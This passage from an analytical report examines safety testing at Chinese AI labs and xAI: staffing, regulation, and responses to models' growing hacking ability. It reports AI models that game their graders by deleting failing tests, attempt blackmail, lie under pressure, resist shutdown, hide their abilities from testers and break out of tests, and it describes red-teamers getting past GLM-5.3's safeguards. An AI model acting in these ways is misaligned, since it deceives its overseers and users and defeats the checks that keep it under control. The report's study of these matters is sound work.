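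The community has grown since. Graylin and colleagues describe Shanghai AI Lab as perhaps China's most technically capable evaluator of frontier models. Its OpenCompass software covers hundreds of tests, and because the lab also trains large models, its staff know how training choices affect the results. In Beijing, Tsinghua University works on international evaluation standards, and a group led by the scientist Zeng Yi studies catastrophic risks.

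Competition for these people has grown too. New AI-related job postings rose by 36.5% in 2024 and by 74.1% in 2025, according to figures from the recruitment platform Boss Zhipin reported by Caixin Global. A researcher who can build a safety test can usually also build a training environment for coding agents, and a company with a product to launch may pay more for the second skill. The shortage is probably worst among specialists who combine skills, such as biologists who know how to elicit a model's full ability, and hiring graduates with a year or two of experience won't fill those roles.

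Start-ups can also look abroad for safety staff. Wu and colleagues found that MiniMax had 16 vacancies in San Francisco and others in London, Singapore and Berlin. The British AI Security Institute and Google DeepMind are based in London, so MiniMax was already hiring in a city with many experienced evaluators. Some of them would refuse to work for a Chinese company, and others would face legal or security obstacles, but a search would cost little.

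### Researchers without a release routine

Hiring safety researchers doesn't ensure that a company tests its models before release. ByteDance had a Responsible AI team before October, yet by SemiAnalysis's count, at most four of its releases had a published safety result. The team may have tested models privately, or it may have written papers and advised colleagues while other people decided when to launch. In either case, the team wouldn't have had to produce a result by a particular date.

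A safety routine needs someone with the authority to enforce it. At the national level, Graylin and colleagues found little public evidence that Shanghai AI Lab can legally demand early access to models from Alibaba, Tencent or DeepSeek, or that its findings automatically affect regulators' approval. Its researchers can discover a danger in a competitor's model, but the competitor doesn't have to wait for their results before releasing it.

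ByteDance's new department may face a milder version of this problem. Yan Lin reports to Wu Yonghui, who is also responsible for Seed's models. That should give the safety researchers early access to each model and a direct route to someone who can delay it. But Wu will also want competitive models out on time, and the department's reported tasks don't include approving or blocking a release. If its researchers find something alarming shortly before a launch, Wu will presumably have to side with either them or the launch team.

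Some companies may have a safety-testing routine that outsiders don't see. Zhipu told the Future of Life Institute that it released the same version of its latest flagship model that went through the final round of safety evaluations. If so, Zhipu runs tests late enough to be informative. That is better practice than Google DeepMind reported for Gemini 3.1 Pro, to which it made very minor changes between testing and release. Zhipu didn't say what the final round covered, and its safety staff mostly work on jailbreaks and filters.

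Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese frontier labs generally treat safety as compliance with government rules, which they already find burdensome. New researchers at such a company are likely to be assigned whatever the next official filing requires, and ten people can spend a year on that work without running one dangerous-capability evaluation. The first real evidence that Seed tests its models routinely would be two consecutive launches with results from the same tests.

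## What people at the labs say

Published records, test results and staff numbers rarely show why a developer skipped a test. Employees might know, and in 2026 several talked about safety to visitors, to reporters or in public posts. But few of them worked on safety, and most had a reason to make their company look better or worse than it was.

### Visits to Chinese labs

In June 2026 the writer Niko McCarty published notes on a visit to DeepSeek. McCarty, who had met the company's heads of data and infrastructure, wrote that staff answered "no" to a question about red teaming. The post later disappeared, perhaps because it was wrong or because it embarrassed the hosts.

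Neither head would run safety tests, but both would probably have noticed a large testing programme, since red teamers need computing power and their findings become training data. They could easily have missed a small one. Their "no" is fairly believable because hosts trying to impress a visitor had good reason to say yes. But it is too strong if taken literally, because DeepSeek has to test its chatbot on sensitive questions for Chinese regulators, and somebody trained V4 Pro to refuse the plain requests that FAR.AI sent it. The two heads probably meant that nobody at DeepSeek attacked its models the way red teamers at OpenAI or Anthropic do, though their answer doesn't explain why.

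Six months later DeepSeek published its risk policy. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that the company's new ethics committee draws members from several teams, including one for *anquan*, a Chinese word that covers both safety and security. DeepSeek may have formed this team after McCarty's visit, or the team may have already existed and the two heads didn't think of its work as red teaming.

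That spring, a larger group of foreign writers and engineers toured Chinese labs including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and Alibaba Cloud. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* and White's *Eight Days in China* apparently describe the same trip, so they don't independently confirm each other.

Technicians at Moonshot told the visitors that AI safety research was "overrated". They saw little need to study the dangers of superintelligence in their own models because the company was so short of computing power. They may have meant that a company with few chips can't build anything dangerously intelligent, or that Moonshot couldn't spare chips for the research. The first reading, which implies that they doubted the risk, fits better with their other remarks. One technician worried more about jobs than about existential risks, and defined artificial general intelligence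 (AGI) as the point at which AI could do his job as well as he could.

A lab doesn't have to believe in superintelligence to see why it should test whether its model can carry out cyberattacks, so neither reading justifies the lack of such a test. Within three months of the visit, British and American testers found that Moonshot's K3 could attack small, weakly defended business systems without human help.

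A developer who trained agents at a company that Lingua Sinica doesn't name took the dangers more seriously. The developer said the hardest part of the job was stopping the agent from hacking websites. The team had written its own safety framework, drawing partly on METR's work. Other technicians had also spent months working on agent safety before China's internet regulator issued its opinions on the subject, so they weren't merely complying with rules. A company like this could still get an F from the Future of Life Institute because its framework is unpublished. But a framework written to stop agents from hacking websites might not include tests for other risks, such as biological weapons.

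White writes that most major labs had safety researchers doing genuine work, mainly on content moderation, compliance and misuse. He is a technology chief at the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, and has hosted Chinese researchers at its conferences, so he had relationships to protect. Still, his description fits what ByteDance and Zhipu have disclosed about their safety staff.

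Lingua Sinica also reports that competition put companies under commercial pressure to get agents to market as quickly as possible, and that even labs with plenty of computing power tended to leave problems for later. That is evidence against a chip shortage being the main cause. People in the industry seemed to expect the government to rein them in eventually, and wanted to do as much as possible before then.

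This evidence comes from a few conversations at each company. If ten of Moonshot's roughly 300 employees worked on safety, a visitor who met five employees at random would have about an 84% chance of meeting none of the ten. The hosts also had an interest in promoting their models. *The Beijing News* quoted an unnamed source from the tour who called it a good opportunity to spread the influence of Chinese models overseas. Formal meetings made people more guarded. In one conference room, a Chinese policy expert mentioned safety researchers' concern that any individual could now drive frontier progress. When a visitor then asked whether open source was a worry, the expert paused and said "no".

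The informal remarks are more useful. Technicians who wanted to please foreign experts would be unlikely to have called safety research overrated unless they believed it or did not realize that the experts might mind.

### What founders and researchers say

At DeepSeek, Liang Wenfeng decides whether a launch should wait for a test, a decision technicians don't usually make. He talked to investors for nearly four hours in May 2026, and a transcript leaked in July. 李 and 温 (2026), in *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, write that an institutional investor in DeepSeek confirmed the transcript was genuine. Huxiu published the full text in *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”（全文）* (2026), with a warning that software transcribed and tidied the recording without marking who was speaking, and that neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed the transcript.

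Liang called restraint DeepSeek's core strategy. The company would work only on what led directly to AGI, such as reasoning and agents, and leave out things like video generation. At one point it didn't even want to look after its chatbot's users. A company run this way will test for dangerous capabilities only if Liang considers the tests part of the main work. Leaving them out would be a decision about priorities and needn't reflect hostility to safety.

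Some of Liang's remarks make a lack of capacity harder to believe. He said the company tries to keep assigned projects to less than half of employees' time and lets them spend the rest on whatever interests them, so a researcher who wanted to attack V4 before its release could have found time to do it. He also said doubling the price of DeepSeek's models would hardly reduce their use, but he kept the price low because he considered the current profit reasonable. A small price rise could therefore have paid for safety work if it was short of money.

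Computing power was scarcer. According to 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), Liang said DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips and was trying to catch up with American labs using a twentieth of their computing power. Assuming each chip cost $2 an hour, running all of them would cost $960,000 a day, and a thorough evaluation with a $200,000 computing budget would use the equivalent of about five hours of the company's total computing power.

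DeepSeek sounds badly suited to routines. Its founder, Liang, told investors that it had "no organisation", no performance targets and no written vision. This management style may be why the safety result it published with V3 never became a routine.

On 11 July 2026, Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, sent staff a letter announcing a two-year programme. *“巨浪已来”，智谱创始人唐杰内部信曝光，重磅计划公布* (2026), a report by National Business Daily, lists its four aims as long tasks, teams of autonomous agents, models that train themselves, and safety governance. Tang wrote that stronger abilities require firmer constraints. He promised resources on the order of ten billion, without naming a currency, for mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its decisions.

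If Tang meant yuan, that is about $1.4 billion, enough for about twelve $160,000 evaluations a day for two years. It is also several times what Zhipu was earning. 36Kr's *智谱创始人唐杰发布内部信* (2026) puts the annualised revenue of Zhipu's online model platform in March at 1.7 billion yuan, so Tang would need investors' money. Investors were probably among his intended readers, because the letter reached the press the day he sent it, three days after some of Zhipu's early shareholders became free to sell their shares.

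The letter is good evidence that Tang doesn't dismiss the risks. He wants to build systems that rewrite their own code inside a secure environment, and evidently sees that he'll need some control over them. The letter is weaker evidence of safety work. Interpretability research might one day explain why a model deceives people, but it can't replace a test of whether the current model can break into a company network. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 the month before the letter without publishing such a test.

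Popa (2026) reports in *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* that Tang also argues that AI security comes from openness, not barriers. A founder who believes this may see releasing the weights as a contribution to safety rather than something that has to wait for safety tests. Tang had a commercial reason to make the argument, because Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to China's best open models. If openness makes AI safer, Zhipu should also publish its safety test results.

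Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, writes kernels, the low-level programs that make a model run fast on its chips, and expects AI to match his work within a year. In a September 2026 blog post translated by Zhang, he argued that even if he slowed down or sabotaged training, other companies' models would end his career: "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too." He also feared a future in which only a few companies controlled the best AI, and he especially distrusted Anthropic. He had joined DeepSeek because it gave its models away.

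Liu clearly thinks AI can do harm, so doubt about the risks can't explain his choice. But his argument is about stopping work on a model, not testing one. The post is also his own opinion, and DeepSeek has neither endorsed it nor asked him to take it down.

Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the kind of risk that American companies were debating (Thorbecke 2026, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*). He suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up, which would require chips that Huawei sells. His doubt may be fair for self-improving AI, but K3 had already shown in July that it was out of date for cyberattacks.

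The suggestion that followers rely on the leading companies' work comes from someone outside the labs, Martin Chorzempa, a researcher at the Peterson Institute for International Economics. He told Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, that Chinese labs see themselves as fast followers and think they can "piggyback" on American alignment and security work. He may be right, but copying a leader's safety methods is different from skipping a test because the leader has run it. The Moonshot technicians' reason was a shortage of chips, not that Anthropic had already done the work.

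### One company, several reasons

The table sorts the remarks by the explanation that each best supports.

| Company | Speaker | Remark | Best supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Heads of data and infrastructure | No red teaming | No explanation in particular |
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng | A twentieth of American labs' computing power | Missing resources |
| DeepSeek | Liu Shengyu | Rivals would carry on anyway | Commercial pressure |
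| Moonshot | Technicians | Safety research is "overrated" | Disbelief in the risk |
| Moonshot | Technicians | Too few chips to worry about superintelligence | Disbelief, or missing resources |
| Moonshot | A researcher | Without open source, nobody would know the company | Commercial pressure |
| Zhipu | Tang Jie | Huge investment in interpretability | Work planned or under way |
| Huawei | Eric Xu | Chinese AI may be too weak to meet these risks | Disbelief in the risk |
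| Unnamed | Agent developer | Internal framework based partly on METR's work | Work under way but unpublished |

Moonshot's staff gave as many as three explanations during one visit, and they could all be true. A company short of chips that needs attention from foreign programmers will find it convenient to believe that safety research is overrated. It might still believe this if it had more chips, and it would still be under pressure to launch after hearing a persuasive talk about risk.

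People at DeepSeek also gave different reasons, but Liang's matter more than Liu's because Liang, unlike Liu, can delay a release. If Liang required V5 to pass a cyberattack test, Liu's views on the arms race wouldn't affect whether the test took place.

### xAI's safety team

xAI had a safety team in 2025 but then lost most of the team's senior members, so a lack of money or local specialists can't explain much of the company's safety gap. Norman Mu, who led the team working on the safety of the trained models, left late that year. In a farewell post, he called leading it a privilege and listed its work, including xAI's first risk management framework, its first model cards and several rounds of safety training. Vincent Stark, the head of product safety, and Alex Chen, who led work on the model's personality and behaviour, left at about the same time.

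Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who led research and safety, followed on 10 February 2026. He was the sixth of the twelve founders to leave, according to *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026). Ba thanked Musk and promised to stay close to the team. Mu's and Ba's friendly goodbyes are better evidence that the safety team existed and did real work than a bitter complaint would be, but both may hold shares in the company, which would give them a reason to be polite.

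Anonymous former employees were much harsher. "Safety is a dead org at xAI," one told The Verge for *What’s behind the mass exodus at xAI?*, published that week. Another said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company". According to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*, the second source said Musk saw safety measures as censorship and deliberately pushed to make the model less restricted. Many staff had also grown disillusioned with Grok's sexual content. Futurism's *Safety Last* also reports a complaint that xAI was "stuck in the catch-up phase" and never got clearly ahead of OpenAI or Anthropic.

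Several outlets carried these quotations, but they all come from The Verge and, it seems, from two people. Both had left the company and may have resented it. "Zero safety" must also be an exaggeration, since xAI had published some evaluations by June. But that month the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, working from other evidence, found no sign of a meaningful safety team.

Musk described the departures as part of a reorganisation to "improve speed of execution". Fortune (2026) reports that he told a staff meeting that some people suit the early stages of a company better than the later ones. He replied to the criticism about safety that "everyone's job is safety" (MEXC, *Everyone’s job is safety*, 2026).

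Shared responsibility can work for everyday faults that an engineer might notice, such as a chatbot giving dangerous advice. It doesn't work for a biological evaluation, which needs a specialist, or for delaying a launch, which needs a named decision-maker.

Musk's reported dislike of censorship explains only part of the gap. It is a reason to train Grok to refuse less, but not to skip dangerous-capability evaluations. Testing whether Grok can break into a hospital's network doesn't restrict what users can ask it.

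Devin Kim's lawsuit concerns an earlier period. Kim, a former xAI engineer, says he repeatedly told his supervisors that the company was failing to prioritise safety while developing Grok. He claims that xAI wrongfully fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to give its leaders a presentation on safety, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). This is only Kim's account, and xAI may have had other reasons to dismiss him. But if he is right, the problem began as a decision by managers, who were resisting safety work while xAI still had Mu's team to do it.

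General turnover is the best alternative explanation. xAI was losing people across the company, and Fortune reports that it paused Macrohard, its project to build an AI office worker, after the project's leader left. Safety staff might have left as part of that turnover, without anyone intending to close their team. But turnover doesn't easily explain why xAI had apparently not rebuilt the team four months after Ba left. By August the company had enough skilled people to bring Grok 4.6 close to the best model.

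On this evidence, xAI had a capacity gap by mid-2026, but its own decisions had probably caused or at least prolonged it. Even if Musk changed his mind, the gap would take time to close, because new testers would first have to rebuild the knowledge Mu's team had.

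## What changed when rules or risks changed

When a developer faces a new demand, the speed and quality of its response are rough evidence of whether it already had the skill to meet it. Between 2023 and 2026, governments in China, Europe and California placed new demands on AI developers, and a scientific journal placed one on DeepSeek. Some models also became good enough at hacking to worry the companies that built them.

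### How Chinese companies learned to test content

China's rules for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. Before offering a chatbot to the public, a company must assess the model and register it with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The company sends its assessment, blocked keywords and test questions to the regulator's provincial office, and gives officials an account so they can question the model themselves. The provincial office forwards the file to Beijing, where officials may test the model again. The company can launch once it has a registration number.

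The rules set no standard for how well a model had to perform. In February 2024, TC260, a standards committee under the regulator, set numerical standards in a technical document called TC260-003. China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) describes the committee's main job as turning official policy into instructions engineers can follow. The document lists 31 risks in five groups, including violations of "core socialist values", discrimination and commercial misconduct.

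| What the company checks | Minimum amount | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 samples | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to general test questions | 1,000 drawn from a bank of 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 drawn from a bank of 500 | At least 95% refused |
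| Questions the model should answer | 300 drawn from a bank of 500 | At most 5% refused |

The requirement in the last row stops a company from passing with a model that refuses everything. Its questions cover subjects such as Chinese history, culture and ethnic groups, which a nervous developer might block entirely.

A national standard replaced TC260-003 in November 2025. According to AI Safety in China, it still covers 31 risks and sets numerical benchmarks, and it requires tests in several languages if the service supports them. The standard is officially "recommended", but companies can't register without the documents it describes. A companion standard calls for fine-tuning a model on at least 200 examples for each risk, or 6,200 in all. Ten annotators each writing 60 examples a day could finish in about two weeks.

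Start-ups met the rules quickly. Zhipu and MiniMax were among the first companies to win approval, on 31 August 2023, 16 days after the rules took effect. A draft had been public since April, so they had about four and a half months to prepare. Moonshot, founded that March, opened Kimi to the public in November. Some companies struggled at first. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that the company had failed its first attempt, received no clear explanation, asked other companies what they had done, and passed on the second try after several months.

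The company made mistakes, learned from its peers and then passed, as a company with a capacity gap should when it has no choice. Companies also wrote 20,000 or more test questions, far above the document's minimum of 3,000, presumably because officials could ask questions of their own.

### How much of the skill carries over

The test software and the habit of checking before launch are useful for any kind of safety testing. Companies also learned to remove unwanted material from training data, and the same method can limit a model's dangerous knowledge.

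The pass marks carry over badly. A model passes the general test with 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000, which may be tolerable for rude or politically awkward replies. A criminal can keep asking until one answer is useful. If a model gives a harmful answer with probability *q* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one harmful answer in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

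If each attempt has a 10% chance of success (*q*), at least one of ten independent attempts will succeed 65% of the time. A real attacker's attempts are rarely independent, because a model may refuse the same request every time, but an attacker also rewords requests and learns from refusals. A dangerous-capability evaluation therefore has to look for the model's best performance rather than the average that a content test measures.

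By late 2025, Chinese companies had two years of experience with the content rules. A large state-affiliated think tank then tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks, according to AI Safety in China. Experience with the content rules had evidently not taught developers to build such safeguards, and the rules had not pushed them to learn. An early technical document behind the national standard mentioned models that deceive people, copy themselves, write malware or help make biological and chemical weapons. The drafters deleted that passage before the public draft and never restored it, although other Chinese policy documents do discuss such dangers.

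Official testers may close part of this gap. AI Safety in China reports that in February 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to a safety benchmark that originally covered content and adversarial attacks. If the regulator ever required models to pass the new parts, companies would already have a procedure for submitting them for testing.

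### Transparency laws in Europe and California

Since 2 August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them (including with adversarial tests), reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. For models already on the market by 2 August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission could not impose fines until August 2026.

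Most of the European documents go to the Commission's AI Office, so the public may never see them. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply. Mistral signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, focuses on public disclosure. The law counts a developer as large if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and has annual revenue above $500 million. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

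These thresholds exempt some fast followers. A common estimate of the computing used to train a language model is:

operations = 6 × parameters active for each token × tokens of training data

DeepSeek's V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.3 × 10²⁴ training operations. That is about a third of the 10²⁵ operations at which the European law presumes systemic risk, and a thirtieth of California's threshold. Newer models are larger, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. Still, a company that reaches high ability with less compute may have to file less paperwork with regulators than a less efficient competitor.

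#### xAI's late documents

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a system card. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the company publicly within days. xAI had also missed its own deadline for turning a draft safety framework into a final one. On 20 August it published both the framework and a model card for Grok 4, 42 days after the launch.

The new European duties can't fully explain the change, because Grok 4 was on the market before they began, which gave xAI two more years to comply. But xAI had signed the safety chapter of the code three weeks before it published the card, and may have wanted to show that it took the commitment seriously. Public embarrassment is at least as likely a cause. Either way, if xAI could produce a card in six weeks, it could have prepared one before launch, or may already have had most of the results.

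The card reports how often Grok 4 complied with harmful requests, how well it resisted hijacking, and how it scored on tests of biology, chemistry and hacking. xAI acknowledged that the model beat human experts on some biology tests and said it had added filters for requests about biological and chemical weapons. But most of the tests were published question sets that a few engineers could run in days, and none measured how much the model would help a novice in a laboratory.

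xAI's safety limits were weaker than its tests. The framework allowed the company to deploy a model that lied in just under half of the cases on a test of honesty under pressure. Grok 4 lied in 43% of them. Grok 4.1, released in November 2025, lied in 49% with reasoning switched on, and its tendency to flatter users had risen too. The company published a card for Grok 4.1 with the launch, so documentation had become more of a routine, but the model had become less honest and still passed.

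California's law requires large developers to describe how they use risk assessments in deciding whether to deploy a model. In June 2026, five months after the law took effect, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no such procedure in xAI's framework. By then, most senior members of xAI's safety team had left.

#### Meta and Mistral

Meta published a safety framework in February 2025, before either law applied. In its model card for Llama 4 that April, Meta said it had tested whether the model would help with weapons and cyberattacks, but gave no scores. Meta summarised its tests for such risks when it launched Muse Spark in April 2026, and had Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, examine the model. California's law, which had taken effect three months earlier, may have prompted this. Meta had also reorganised its AI research under new leaders and stopped releasing the weights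 of its best model, and either change could also have improved its testing.

Mistral made the broadest commitment in Europe by signing the whole code, but it published the least. Nearly a year later, in June 2026, it still had no public safety framework. The AI Office may hold documents that outsiders can't see, so the missing framework doesn't prove that Mistral broke its commitment. But the legal duty to write documents for regulators gave Mistral's customers almost no information.

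### What a journal got from DeepSeek

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 with no safety results and submitted a paper about it to the journal *Nature* the following month. Eight outside experts reviewed the paper. According to a *Nature* editorial, reviewers pointed out that the paper lacked information about safety tests, including how easily someone could build an unsafe model from R1's open weights. DeepSeek added a section on safety, and *Nature* published the paper on 17 September.

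The added tests were broad for a company with such a thin record. DeepSeek compared R1 with competitors' models on public safety benchmarks and on 1,120 questions of its own. It also tested R1 in dozens of languages and against jailbreaks. The researchers rated the model's own safety as moderate, about as safe as the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. R1 did better with DeepSeek's "risk control system", a filter that looks for suspicious words and then has another model review the conversation. Without the filter, jailbreaks sharply increased the share of unsafe answers.

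Anyone who downloaded R1 got the model without the filter, and people had been downloading it for eight months. The reviewers could improve the paper, but they couldn't change what DeepSeek had already released. DeepSeek mostly measured whether R1 would give harmful answers. It didn't test whether those answers would help someone break into a network or grow a pathogen, so the paper is no evidence that DeepSeek could run dangerous-capability evaluations.

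The DeepSeek case is good evidence about simpler tests. *Nature* accepted the paper in July 2025, five months after DeepSeek submitted it, and the researchers also made other revisions in that time. When DeepSeek published V3.2 that December, it had people who had run these tests and presumably still had the software, yet it reported no safety results. In the earlier model's terms, publication in *Nature* had raised *R*, the developer's own gain from testing, while an ordinary launch offered no such gain.

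### Zhipu delays the weights of GLM-5.3

In 2026 some developers changed their behaviour because of what their models could do. Zhipu introduced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks, saying the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company needed to strengthen its controls first. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu gave selected security partners access in controlled environments during that time. A researcher at Concordia AI knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly giving safety as its reason for delaying weights, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026).

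Two months earlier, Zhipu had released GLM-5.2 without any results on cyberattacks. The model card for GLM-5.3 has a section on them, from which Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, takes these scores:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding known flaws) | 77.2 | 84.5 |
| ExploitBench (developing working attacks) | 24.4 | 54.4 |
| ExploitGym, two hours | 29 | 105 |
| ExploitGym, six hours | 39 | 130 |

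Both models have the same base, so the whole gain came from later training. Zhipu called the ability "emergent" and said it had developed faster than expected. But Axios reports that the company had also let the model practise cyber tasks to make it better at finding flaws. Zhipu must therefore have expected some improvement, though it may not have expected one this large.

Much of the expertise came from outside Zhipu. The company worked with researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and with at least six security teams, including Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. Together they confirmed 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). A company of about a thousand people could therefore assemble a strong group of cyber testers when it wanted to. Cyber testing also offered Zhipu a commercial incentive that biological testing cannot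 match, because a score that alarms safety researchers can attract customers who need software checked for flaws.

GLM-5.3's safeguards were much less impressive than its capability test results. Zhipu said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards in place. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor that benefits from the comparison. But their result fits CAISI's earlier finding that GLM-5.2 refused openly malicious requests and still wrote attack code in longer tasks.

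Two weeks is also a short head start for defenders. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only through a programme for trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws. Fasano and colleagues say comparable models arrived about five months later. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Zhipu's temporary restrictions with those at OpenAI and Anthropic, where organisations must still register to use the models most capable of cyberattacks. Cornelißen thinks outsiders can't judge what the delay achieved, and finds it more newsworthy that a company known for fast releases postponed one at all.

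Zhipu had reasons not to wait longer. Cheung and Wang (2026) report in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that Zhipu's product director, Li Zixuan, has said foreign customers won't accept a Chinese company's online service unless the company is open. A senior engineer at Zhipu also told them that publishing weights changes little, since few people have the hardware to run such models at scale. The hardware is a barrier, because even the most compressed version of GLM-5.3 takes up 217 gigabytes, but a criminal group could rent the machines.

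### Moonshot removes hacking data

Moonshot's researchers noticed that Kimi's ability to exploit software flaws kept rising with more post-training. Maier (2026) writes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that they traced the rise to security material in the training data and security tasks among the model's exercises. Before releasing K3.1 Pro in October 2026, they removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

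They then measured the effect of the removal on tasks in which the model received a program's source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had to take control of the program by exploiting a recently disclosed flaw. The targets included the Linux kernel. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, while the released version solved 81.0%. The failure rate doubled, but the released version still beat its predecessor, K3.

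This comparison is the best evidence of skill among the responses in 2026. Within 100 days of launching K3, Moonshot found the source of an unwanted ability, trained a second version of a very large model and designed a difficult test. Companies had already learned to filter training data to comply with Chinese content rules, so Moonshot may have been adapting a method it knew. It did the work with the same limited supply of chips that its technicians had cited as a reason not to study the dangers of superintelligence.

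The decision to release the weights was more lenient than the research. Moonshot aims "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The company argued that K3.1 Pro met this standard because stronger closed models had been public for at least three months. Under this rule, the permitted level of danger rises whenever OpenAI or Anthropic releases a stronger model. The comparison also equates hosted models that have safeguards with weights that anyone can alter. Moonshot would have had to say whether 81% was too high if it had used a fixed threshold.

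### DeepSeek works on reward hacking

Reward hacking happens when a model exploits flaws in how it is graded instead of doing the task, for example by deleting a failing test so that a program appears to work. In October 2026, AI Safety in China covered DeepSeek's measures against this behaviour in agents. These measures matter for safety because a model that learns to deceive its graders may also deceive its users. They also bear directly on sales, since customers don't want to pay for a coding agent that pretends to have fixed a fault.

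DeepSeek's work on reward hacking is weak evidence that its priorities had changed, since a company would do this work even if its managers dismissed every warning about AI. The work does suggest that DeepSeek's engineers can study and correct undesirable behaviour in agents, and much of that skill would help them deal with the blackmail that V4 Pro attempted in Agarwal's test. The risk policy that DeepSeek published two months later is better evidence because it does little for sales, but it has not yet been tested in a major launch.

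### Framework 3.0 and the tiers for open weights

On 14 September 2026, TC260 released version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, prepared with research institutes and companies under the internet regulator's guidance (Xinhua, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026). Version 2.0, released a year earlier, warned that open models would make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. The only technical remedy it proposed was to assess more carefully how flaws spread from open models, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found this unsatisfying.

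TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is more concrete about the dangers than the previous version. It states that users can remove or weaken an open model's safeguards and that the developer can't repair every copy. It describes models that resisted being shut down, hid their abilities from testers or broke out of a test to attack a real system. It also has an appendix on managing the risks of agents. Chinese developers can no longer say that their country's authorities treat AI safety only as a matter of content.

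It still doesn't have to do anything. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar, described the framework as guidance that regulators can use as a yardstick when they supervise a company, in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* had likewise called the first version a "toolbox" and not a new law. Among the Chinese measures that matter here, the binding ones cover content and the ones that cover dangerous capabilities don't bind:

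| Measure | Date | Status | Dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration of public chatbots | August 2023 | Binding | Not in the required tests |
| National standard on basic security | November 2025 | "Recommended", but needed for registration | Left out |
| Framework 3.0 | September 2026 | Guidance | Covered |
| Three tiers for open weights | Proposed in May 2026 | Not in legislation by August | Covered |
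| Export controls on AI hacking tools | October 2026 | Draft, open for comment | Cyberattacks only |

Chen Bing, a scholar at Nankai University, set out the three tiers at a meeting convened by China's Supreme People's Court. Developers could release basic models after filing paperwork, but would need a security assessment and export approval for frontier models. They would generally not release the weights of models that affect national security. Cheung and Wang think Beijing is moving towards such a system. By early July, the commerce ministry had already called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models.

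### Which causes fit the dates

Several things could have caused the changes in 2026, but the order of events counts against some of them. Framework 3.0 can't have prompted Zhipu's delay, because it came out a month later. The draft export controls appeared about a week before K3.1 Pro, too late to have prompted Moonshot's curbs, because the company must have filtered its data earlier. But companies sometimes know what officials are planning, and some had helped write the framework. Zhipu's decision to delay its weights came about five weeks after news of the ministry's meetings, so it may have wanted to show that Beijing didn't need to impose limits.

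Moonshot wasn't among the companies reported at those meetings, yet it went further than Zhipu by training some of the hacking ability out of its model. This makes it more likely that both companies were responding to their models' growing abilities, perhaps helped by the tests that UK AISI / CAISI ran on K3. If so, disbelief had been part of the problem, and the developers' own measurements had started to reduce it. But both companies responded only on cyberattacks, where they had scores, skilled engineers and interested customers. Neither published a comparable response on biology, so their progress doesn't show how quickly they could learn a subject further from their ordinary work.

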